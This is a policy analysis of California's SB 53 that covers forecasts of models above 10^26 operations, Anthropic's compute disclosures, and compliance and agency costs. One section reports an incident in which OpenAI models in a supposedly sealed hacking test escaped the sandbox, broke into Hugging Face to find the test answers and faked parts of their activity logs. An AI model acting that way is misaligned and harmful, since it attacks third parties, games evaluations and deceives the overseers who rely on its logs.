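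The last column shows the effect of a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that looks up the largest existing run every three months and applies the duty to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The median stays at 14 to 16 models a year, which would let an agency plan its staffing. But developers would have to know the size of the largest run, which most laboratories keep secret. A relative threshold therefore does badly on early notice and outside verification, two of California's criteria for a definition.

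On Kumar and Manning's figures, the fixed 10^26 threshold covers 7 new models in 2025, about half as many as the moving threshold. In 2026 the fixed threshold covers 17 and the moving one 15. By 2028 the fixed threshold covers 34 new models and the moving one still only 15. On these figures, 10^26 was rather strict as a way of tracking the frontier in 2025 and about right in 2026, and it becomes loose after that.

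Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% range. For 2023, for example, the method gave a range of 13 to 44 models above 10^24, and the database has 19. They consider this strong support for the forecast, but the test was fairly easy because they had used data from the same years to set the method's assumptions. It shows that the method can reproduce past counts, but not that the pattern of compute spending will last until 2028.

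They acknowledge several other weaknesses in the forecast. The database leaves out models that never became notable, and its coverage is worse for models further behind the frontier. By 2028, a model just above 10^26 would have about a hundredth of the largest model's training compute, so the forecast probably undercounts the models that a law would cover needlessly. On the other hand, it includes models released only in countries such as China, which American and European rules wouldn't apply to, and possibly image and video generators that don't count as general-purpose AI. Some developers may also keep training runs below the threshold to avoid the law.

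### What Epoch AI had counted

Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of two publicly available models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25 in April 2025. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the forecast range. The forecast for models above 10^26 was seven by December, compared with the two counted in April.

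This count comes from the first few months of the forecast period, so it is weak evidence about 2028. Epoch also has to estimate most of its figures, because developers rarely publish their training compute. If its estimates run high, the counts of models above 10^26 and 10^25 will be too high, and so will any forecast built on them.

### From models to filings and firms

For someone who wants to track the frontier, the law would needlessly cover about 66 of the 81 models, which is the total minus the 15 released in 2028 within a factor of ten of the largest. The 66 is approximate because it is the difference between two medians.

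But SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model, so most of the 66 would need no new report in 2028. Of the 34 models released that year, 15 would be near the frontier, so the unnecessary new reports would come from the other 19. The cumulative total therefore overstates the yearly burden on developers and readers of the reports, although an annual audit or a licence that needed renewing could apply to every model still in use.

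Fewer firms than models cross the threshold, because one firm can release several models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as applying to only a handful of actors. Kumar and Manning don't forecast the number of firms, but their assumptions limit how many can train at the largest scale. If the largest run takes 50% of all training compute, at most two developers can carry out a run that large in the same year, compared with at most 20 if it takes 5%.

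California's revenue threshold then exempts smaller developers from most of the duties. Affiliates' revenue counts, so the revenue of Google DeepMind's parent company alone puts it well over the $500 million threshold.

The screen may exempt many firms from the full duties but few models. Suppose that in 2028 six large companies each release five models above 10^26 operations and four small companies release one each. The screen would exempt four of the ten firms (40%) but only four of the 34 models (12%). If large companies release most of the models above the line, the screen mainly protects start-ups, and a large company still has to publish a full report on a minor model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The screen will matter more as cheaper computing lets smaller firms train models of that size.

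Covering a large company's minor models unnecessarily may add little burden, however, because the company would need its safety framework for its best model anyway. Each extra model requires only another transparency report, with its summary of risk assessments.

### Anthropic's figures of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders released information that makes the forecast harder to use. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, responded to a similar release by OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan said in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

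Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, made the same point on X. He added that some of these models had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities, and that many had used far less than 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, gives his reasons for publishing. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that much of the recent improvement in AI has come from better algorithms. He accepted that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing the figures, but thought the question had become too important to keep them secret.

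If he is right, a company can release one of the best models in the world and owe California no transparency report on it. If the company has trained a larger model, it may still count as a frontier developer and owe a safety framework and incident reports. But its reports on individual models would cover only the larger ones.

The statement leaves open which models are below the threshold. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about what the figures mean for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's two largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If so, the threshold still covers Anthropic's best models and misses only those slightly behind them. That would be a less serious gap than missing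 the frontier, though some of the missed models were leaders when Anthropic released them.

Nesov's revised estimates also show how far off outside estimates can be. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he concluded that some of the Opus models had probably used under 10^26, and he halved his estimate of the computing hardware involved. If the estimates in Epoch's database are wrong by similar amounts, some models counted as above 10^26 are below it. The forecast would also be affected, since Kumar and Manning used those estimates to work out how developers divide compute among models.

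McCandlish didn't say how he counted the compute, which can change the result. He later clarified on X, as backslashN notes, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. SB 53 also counts those stages. It's still unclear whether Anthropic counted failed runs or the compute it used to generate synthetic training data.

The operation count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. By Nesov's figures, older chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as more exact 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips multiply them 4.4 times as fast. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between levels of precision, so two companies could run the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of two to four. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits could become 1.6 × 10^26 or more at 8 bits,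 so a developer near the threshold has some room to choose which side it falls on.

Anthropic's figures also cover only released models, but its charts include three internal ones, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The internal models' training compute isn't known but may well be above 10^26. If it is, large developers' confidential summaries to the state would have to address the risks of using these models internally.

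The figures also don't show what other developers do. McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If that is true, OpenAI's or Google's best models might be far above the threshold while equally good Claude models are below it. The claim flatters Anthropic's engineers, but it doesn't obviously serve the company's policy interests, since McCandlish expects the lower threshold Anthropic has proposed, 10^25, to burden Anthropic more than most developers.

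### Why the same line can catch too many models and too few

These findings are consistent with the forecast that many more models will pass 10^26. A single compute threshold can cover too many models while missing important ones, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability.

Suppose one developer trains a model in early 2025 with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another trains a model in late 2026 with 8 × 10^25 operations. If better methods by then get three times as much out of each operation, the second model is as capable as one that would have needed 2.4 × 10^26 operations in early 2025. It is therefore more capable than the first model, but the law covers only the first because the threshold is 10^26 operations.

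Better methods explain the gap in this example, and a factor of three is plausible. Nesov estimates that methods that became available in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using the new methods could build an equally good model with 10^26. Another improvement of the same size would lower the figure to about 3 × 10^25. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of all AI progress, with larger training runs and more data making up the rest. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much.

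Because of algorithmic progress, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will be more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2025. Someone concerned with absolute danger therefore has more reason to cover the 2028 model, and may regard few of the 81 models as needlessly included. Their main objection is that the threshold leaves out models below it. Someone concerned only with the frontier would object both to those omissions and to needless coverage, because the 2028 model will be behind the frontier even though it is more capable than anything available in 2025.

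Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on its link to a model's loss. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore have very different abilities.

SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a given number of operations may add more ability in that stage than in pretraining, which would make the total a poorer guide to ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of ability, which combines results from many tests, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. Epoch dates the change to April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared and leading laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing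 alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup.

Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a small one with 5 × 10^25. Under SB 53 the large model is a frontier model, but the small one isn't unless the large model's training counts towards its total, which the definition doesn't make clear. If the company keeps the large model for internal use and sells only the small one, the public gets no transparency report on either. A large developer would still have to tell the state about the risks of its internal use, and its framework would apply to the large model.

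**Compute at the time of use.** A developer can let a reasoning model work on an answer for longer or run many copies of a model together, and neither adds to training compute. Kumar and Manning assume a shift towards this kind of compute, with training's share of all AI compute falling from 40% to 30% in 2027. Dean expected it to fall to 20% by the end of that year. Another model by Epoch AI, however, puts training's share at 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028, so the present split is very uncertain. If training's share falls faster than Kumar and Manning assumed, fewer models will pass 10^26, and more of what AI can do will come from compute that the law doesn't count.

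If 19 unnecessary reports a year cost $100,000 each, the total is $1.9 million, which large developers could easily afford. The models that the compute threshold misses are a harder problem, which a test based on spending would partly avoid. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as described by the Reason Foundation, has no compute threshold and applies to any company that has spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. The bill would probably cover an efficient model from a rich laboratory, although it would also cover many ordinary models.

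### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish cited an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as an example of what 10^26 can miss. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment that was meant to be sealed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Their ability came partly from running many copies at once.

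According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had kept the incident outside the law's scope. State officials and journalists gave a different reason at the time. In August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He was referring to the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which does not depend on compute. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the same definition, which requires death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

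Both explanations could be true, since an incident is reportable only if it involves a covered model and fits the definition. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were involved, but their training compute isn't public. Even if both were above 10^26, or the threshold were lowered to 10^25, the attack would probably not have been reportable, because no account of it mentions a death or injury.

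The strongest argument that SB 53 did apply rests on its deception clause, because investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, and a lawyer could argue that faking logs was a separate behaviour. But the behaviour would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the state evidently didn't think the clause applied.

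The attack is therefore weak evidence against the 10^26 threshold in particular, and better evidence that SB 53 requires too little even from the companies it covers. The state's November 2026 review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on advice from four outside experts and recommends that California expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

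## What reporting costs firms: advance estimates and the first year of practice

Nineteen unnecessary reports a year would cost AI developers about $1.9 million, assuming each report costs $100,000. The closest thing to an official figure comes from a federal rule that never took effect.

### The Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies report every quarter on very large AI training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order had told the department to collect this information, and the proposal (Federal Register, 2024) used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The proposal also covered anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster, so its cost estimate isn't only for reporting on models.

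A company that was training such a model, or planned to within six months, would email BIS by a set date each quarter. BIS would reply with questions about the company's training plans, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a follow-up. After its last covered activity, it would have to email BIS for seven more quarters to say it had nothing to report.

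BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It expected that number to grow, but it also planned to update the thresholds, which might limit the growth in a way that a figure fixed in a statute would not.

Industry groups divided the estimated 5,000 hours by 15 companies and got 333 hours each, or about two working weeks a quarter for one person. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took this to be the most that BIS expected any company to spend. But 15 was the largest possible number of companies, so 333 hours was the smallest possible average. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours. BIS didn't explain in the proposal how it arrived at 5,000.

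CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wrote that the estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The Chamber's members also told it the estimate was too low. The Chamber said each report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. Neither group gave its own estimate. Both mainly wanted to report less often. The Chamber asked for one report a year, and CCIA asked for one or two, along with 60 days to answer questions.

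BIS had said that a company with no changes since its last report could simply say so, but CCIA also found the rule's wording unclear about models that a company had already reported and was still running. It asked BIS to accept a short confirmation for those. Otherwise, a company might have to describe the same ageing model every three months.

*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024), written for LawAI, describes a much lighter burden on labs, little more than an email or two every few months. That description fits the notification better than the answers to BIS's questions. Bullock also points out that those questions would not have been limited to the listed topics, so the agency could have asked for much more later without changing the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted changes, such as less frequent reports or narrower questions,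 but neither opposed mandatory reporting.

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) remained a proposal, so nobody could compare the 5,000 hours with the time companies actually spent.

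### How agencies make such estimates, and what they omit

A burden estimate multiplies the number of respondents by the hours the agency thinks each will need, and sometimes by an hourly wage. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the hours often come from an analyst's personal judgement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of these estimates in 2018 and found that 76 had no dollar figure. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The BIS proposal also had no dollar figure. The errors the GAO found run in both directions, so they show that BIS's estimate deserves little trust, but not that it was too low.

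Cost estimates also depend heavily on the hourly rate. Economists working for California estimated that a risk assessment under new state privacy rules would take a firm 120 hours. At $56.40 an hour, a blend of clerical, compliance and legal pay, the total was $6,768. Rinehart notes that a firm paying outside cybersecurity consultants $148 an hour would spend $17,760 on the same hours. At those two rates, BIS's 333 hours would cost about $19,000 and $49,000. At the $395 an hour that Rinehart gives for contract software engineers, they would cost about $132,000.

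Even an accurate count of hours would leave out some of a firm's costs. BIS asked for the results of tests that a company had conducted but didn't require new ones, so its estimate excluded the cost of testing. BIS also didn't estimate the cost of a possible leak. CCIA objected to sending such sensitive material by ordinary email, and both trade groups wanted BIS to exempt it from freedom-of-information requests. An estimate can also be too high if it includes work that the company would have done without the rule.

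Other estimates are higher but no better grounded. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments, told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $148 an hour, that is roughly 3,900 to 5,500 hours per company, and the upper figure is more than BIS estimated for the whole industry.

Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Their estimates were mostly well above the official ones, but Rinehart describes all the estimates as heroic. A language model has no information about which documents a company already has on file, and the cost depends largely on that.

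### Estimates for New York's law and the European Union's

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the same exercise on New York's RAISE bill gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each year after. At $148 an hour, the first year would cost between $158,000 and $416,000. These estimates are for the June 2025 draft, which required regular outside audits and barred the release of unreasonably risky models. The final law has no audit requirement, so they probably overstate its cost.

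The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more detailed. The Future Society, a policy organisation that wanted stricter rules for large models, set out to show that even the most demanding draft of the EU's law was affordable. Besides documentation, that draft required a quality management system and testing by independent experts. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the analysis estimated €644,000 for the company's own additional testing, €410,000 for outside testing, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The Future Society put the total, about €1.4 million, at 0.07% of the nearly €2 billion that a developer would invest.

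The percentage is so small partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 run would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. Compliance at €1.4 million would be about 2% of that, or about 14% if the price of such a run fell to $10 million. So the relative burden of a fixed threshold grows as computing gets cheaper, and is heaviest for firms that have only just become able to afford such a model.

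The rise would probably be smaller than that. The Future Society assumed that testing takes longer as models get larger, because more capable models are less predictable and harder to keep safe. By 2028 a 10^26 model will be ordinary, and its developer could use tests already designed for more capable models.

There is no official estimate of the cost of following the EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can use to comply with the law. The code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The same article cites a 2024 figure from Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for high-risk systems, a separate category in the law that covers uses such as hiring.

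| Duty | Estimate | Who made it | Testing included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's quarterly reports | 333 hours a year per company, if 15 companies report | BIS total, divided by trade groups | No |
| The same | $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company | Peko Wan | Unclear |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 draft with audits | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, 280 to 1,600 a year after | Language models, prompted by Rinehart | Probably in part |
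| EU AI Act, strictest 2023 draft | €1.4 million for a 10^26 model | The Future Society | Yes |

Only the first two rows concern a pure reporting duty, and their costs differ by a factor of more than ten even when the 333 hours are priced at consultants' rates. If a later licence cost $10 million per model, as in the earlier example, its expected cost would exceed that of a $19,000 report once the chance of a licence passed 0.2%, and that of an $815,500 report once the chance passed about 8%. The argument that reporting is cheap therefore depends on the lower estimates, but under those estimates a smaller chance of a later licence is enough to outweigh the cost of reporting.

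### Which costs grow with each model

A large developer pays to write one safety framework and review it each year, however many models it has. It also pays to write a transparency report for each model, though it can reuse much of the previous report.

Companies pay for testing mostly per model, and it is probably the largest compliance cost for a company at the frontier. The Future Society estimated that raising training compute from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP increased testing costs from about €464,000 to €1.05 million, while documentation stayed at €360,000. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments but doesn't specify the tests. Testing counts as a cost of the law only if the company would not have done it anyway. A company that already tests its models pays only for the summary, whereas one writing its first framework may also have to pay for the tests it commits to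 there.

Some of the cost of legal review falls on firms that the law turns out not to cover. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies that develop or deploy frontier models to start with a threshold analysis, and JD Supra's *California SB 53* recommends listing every foundation model a company has trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimating its total compute. A company at 7 × 10^25 operations has to do the same arithmetic as one at 2 × 10^26. Companies that only use or build on other people's models can mostly skip this calculation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says they aren't frontier developers under New York's law.

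Penalties under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, according to Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025). The law bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how well a company follows its own framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If a company thinks it has a 1% chance each year of one maximum penalty, its expected cost is $10,000 a year, which is small compared with the salaries involved. The penalties may have a larger effect on what the company writes. Somebody could later prove a specific safety claim false, so lawyers have a reason to make the documents vaguer.

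The draft described in *SB 53 FAQs* let a developer redact whatever was necessary to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it explained the redactions in general terms and kept an unredacted copy for five years. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, replied that even the explanation might reveal something useful to competitors. Neither side estimated what such disclosures would cost developers. The risk grows with each model, since a report on a new model can reveal more than an updated framework.

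One serious event could trigger reporting deadlines under several laws. California allows 15 days, New York allows 72 hours, and the EU's code allows two to ten days, depending on the harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies reporting deadlines as one difference between these regimes.

Writing the report should be quick. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists only four items for a California report: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Deciding whether the event qualifies under each law may take longer than describing it.

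Other overlaps save money. Future of Privacy Forum (2026) finds that California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a company has to work out its status only once. *SB 53 FAQs* argues that a company already complying with the bills then pending in New York and Michigan would face minimal extra cost from California's. That may be true if California's cost is counted last, but supporters of the other two bills could say the same of theirs, and the company still has to pay to comply with whichever is counted first.

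Covering a model needlessly costs more when the developer has no frontier model, because some compliance costs are per firm and others are per model. Suppose a large developer spends $300,000 a year on its framework and related work and $50,000 on each model's report. If it already has a frontier model, needlessly covering one of its minor models adds only $50,000. But a large developer whose only covered model is an ageing one pays $350,000.

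Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply about 19 unnecessary reports in 2028. If they all come from companies that also have frontier models, the cost on these assumptions is $950,000. If four of them come from four large companies with no frontier models, the cost rises to $2.15 million. The total therefore depends more on how many firms are covered needlessly than on how many models are.

### What SB 53 costs a small firm and a large one

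A compute-only developer has crossed 10^26 operations but has annual revenue of $500 million or less. It avoids nearly all the expensive requirements.

| Item | Compute-only developer | Large frontier developer | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Same, plus summaries of risk assessments and outsiders' part in them | Each new or substantially modified model |
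| Tests behind the report | None required | Whatever its own framework promises | Mostly each model |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish, follow and review it | Once per firm, then yearly |
| Risk summaries on internal use | None | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Per firm, growing with internal use |
| Incident reports | Required | Required | Each incident |
| False statements | Banned, with no civil penalty | Banned, up to $1 million per violation | Each statement |

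A compute-only developer that spent 20 hours on a report and 20 on legal review, at $148 an hour, would pay about $5,900 per model. This estimate may be too high, because a developer that already publishes the required facts in a model card has complied. The main uncertainty is how much legal advice a small firm will think it needs. Clifford Chance's summary describes the $1 million penalty as applying to frontier developers generally, although the Act reserves it for large ones, so a start-up that read only the summary might well hire a lawyer.

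Few firms are in this position so far. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company, as a developer that may do very large training runs without revenue. New York's original bill would have applied its full duties to such a company because the bill's threshold was based on compute spending. Under the versions now in force or about to be, the company would owe only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Universities are another possible case. New York exempts accredited colleges doing academic research, but the Future of Privacy Forum finds no such exemption in California's law.

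### What sponsors and opponents said in 2025

The California Legislature's (2025) September analysis of SB 53 includes arguments from both sides. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, and a coalition of technology equity groups wrote that the bill's requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", and that smaller companies would bear no burden. They added that the covered companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote New York's bill, similarly said it would not require many changes from most AI companies.

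This was a reasonable claim about companies that already published safety frameworks and model cards. ZwillGen points out that the drafters had also left out much of what made SB 1047 expensive, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and full shutdown capabilities. But the claim's baseline is voluntary practice at the leading labs in 2025. A company that crosses the threshold in 2028 may have no such practice. An established lab that wants to test less will also be less free to do so, which is a cost the sponsors intended.

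Chamber of Progress objected to a threshold of $100 million in compute costs. It said the threshold would cover developers of benign systems, miss smaller models that posed real risks, and ignore the changing cost of compute. It preferred a threshold based on capabilities, deployment and particular uses. It also argued that detailed planning for unlikely misuse would divert resources from dealing with actual harms and place a heavy administrative burden on start-ups.

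Its letter criticized an earlier draft, and the enacted law has no compute-cost threshold. The letter's complaint about changing costs also applies more to a threshold of 10^26 operations than to one set in dollars. At Heim and Koessler's mid-2024 price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price halved, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26. As prices fell, a dollar threshold would therefore have covered fewer models of a given size each year, while the enacted threshold covers more.

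The objection about start-ups is also weaker against the final law, because only companies with revenue above $500 million have to write a safety framework. The 10^26 threshold could still cover benign systems, but a small developer would now only have to file a short report.

The sponsors' letter was also out of date. It praised a power for the Attorney General to revise who was covered, which the legislature had already removed. In the draft that *SB 53 FAQs* describes, the transparency rules applied only to companies with both a 10^26 model and more than $100 million in revenue. The final version exempted companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties but gave light duties to developers that meet only the compute threshold, so it is no longer quite true that smaller companies bear no burden.

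### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, but there is still little public evidence of what compliance costs. No developer appears to have published its spending, so the sponsors' claim is hard to check directly. Other evidence suggests that established labs spent little on compliance in the first year.

Much of what the law requires, including model cards, already existed in some form. *SB 53 FAQs* notes that the EU's code of practice already called for safety frameworks more comprehensive than California's, and that the leading US companies had all agreed to comply with the EU law. For them, SB 53 mainly added confidential summaries to the state and penalties for breaking their own frameworks.

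The law also covered fewer events and models than its supporters might have expected. It required no incident report for the Hugging Face attack and, if Anthropic's figures are right, no transparency report for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Costs were low in these cases because the law required no reports, so these low costs don't show that useful reports are cheap to write.

A small number of alleged violations would not show that companies complied, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify what companies say. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Without routine checks, a company could save money by doing less testing than its framework promises, at least until an employee or a journalist noticed.

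The cost of compliance isn't settled either. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, still treats which companies the policy should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be as open choices. It recommends that California strengthen independent assessment and ensure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Each change might make the reports more useful but would raise the cost per firm above its 2026 level.

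### Whether AI tools weaken the objection

AI companies could use their own tools to write the reports required of them. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems will be able to carry out many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. They think this complicates the trade-off between reducing risk and encouraging innovation, particularly for decisions about when and how strictly to regulate AI.

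The Future Society's figures give a rough idea of how much automation could save. For a 10^26 model, documentation and quality management make up about a quarter of the €1.4 million cost. If AI did all of that work for free, testing would still cost €1.05 million. If AI also halved the cost of the company's internal testing, the total saving would reach about €680,000, or 48%. These estimates are for a much more demanding law than SB 53. If a law only requires a company to write up tests it already does, paperwork is a larger share of the cost, so automation should save a larger share too.

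Companies subject to several laws would probably gain the most from using AI to prepare their reports, since it could put the same facts into the different forms that California, New York, Illinois and the EU require, and keep track of their deadlines. That would weaken one of the stronger objections to separate state laws, which is that overlapping rules multiply the work. A compute-only developer has the least to gain, because its report is already short.

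Automation reduces a company's exposure much less than it reduces the work of drafting. A company remains responsible for a false statement in a report that an AI system drafted, so someone has to check it, and the checking may become the main cost. People with authority in the company also still have to decide how to protect trade secrets and how much to reveal about a model's weaknesses, and the hour estimates don't include those decisions.

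The cost of reporting is therefore not falling towards zero, although the hours that technical and legal teams spend assembling answers, which trade groups complained about most in 2024, may fall a long way. If drafting takes less time, reports could also get longer, and officials would still have to read them.

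## What reporting demands of the agencies that receive it

State officials don't have to read most of what SB 53 makes companies write, including the transparency reports and safety frameworks that developers post on their own websites. Developers send the state only reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from a large company's internal use of its models. Both go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which usually handles disasters such as wildfires.

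In most cases, an extra model above 10^26 operations therefore adds almost no work for the state, as the argument for a crude threshold assumes. An extra company or incident adds more work, and the governor's budget proposed two people to handle such companies and incidents.

### What the state has to read

The table follows the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

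| Document | Where it goes | Must an agency review it? | What makes the number grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Developer's website | No | New or substantially modified models |
| Safety framework | Developer's website | No | Large frontier developers |
| Summary of risks from internal use | OES, in confidence | The Act doesn't say so | Large frontier developers |
| Incident report from a developer | OES, in confidence | Yes | Incidents |
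| Incident report from the public | OES, in confidence | No, but OES may | Public concern |

The gap in the third row is surprising because the summaries are the only regular information the state gets about unreleased models. OES must provide a way to submit them and must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But no clause requires anyone to read them, so OES could apparently meet its duties by storing them securely.

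Documents that companies publish on their own websites also create some work for the state. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing or false report, so someone at the state Department of Justice has to notice the problem. They can't tell that a report is missing unless they know that the model's training took more than 10^26 operations, and few developers publish that figure.

### What California expected to spend

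In August 2025 the bill still required incident reports to go to the Attorney General. According to the California Legislature's fiscal analysis that month, the Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it could carry out the bill only with new funding.

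Late amendments then moved incident reporting to OES, and the fiscal estimates made while the bill was pending left out OES's spending. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) reports that the governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for OES, plus eight positions for Justice at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. The subcommittee's staff recommended holding both requests open, so these figures show only what the administration requested.

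The move hardly changed what Justice asked for. Its 2025 estimate covered reviewing incident reports and summaries of independent audits. By March 2026, OES was responsible for reviewing the incident reports and the legislature had dropped the audits, but Justice still requested eight people and slightly more money than before. Routine review may always have been a small part of the estimate, with most of the money meant for investigations and lawsuits, or the estimate may have been too rough to reflect the change.

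Two positions are a tiny share of the 1,914 that OES would have under the same budget. The budget also proposed three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations.

Together the two agencies' requests come to about $2.7 million a year, which is $272,000 for each large developer if there are ten and $68,000 each if there are 40. California would need a portal, a lawyer and someone to read reports even if it covered only one company, so these averages don't measure the cost of over-inclusion. Over-inclusion adds only the cost of the time spent on companies and models that didn't need covering.

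That time is fairly cheap. OES's $618,000 is $309,000 per position, or about $172 an hour if each person works 1,800 hours a year. If a reviewer needs ten hours for each summary, including any follow-up questions, one summary costs the state about $1,700, and a company that files four a year costs the state about $6,900. That is small compared with the $100,000 per model assumed earlier for a firm's own reporting costs, but the estimate holds only while the staff have hours to spare.

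### Why the caseload follows firms and incidents

If every company files its internal-use summary quarterly, 10 large developers would file 40 summaries a year, and 40 developers would file 160. The real number may be lower, because the Act requires a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, and a company that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to send.

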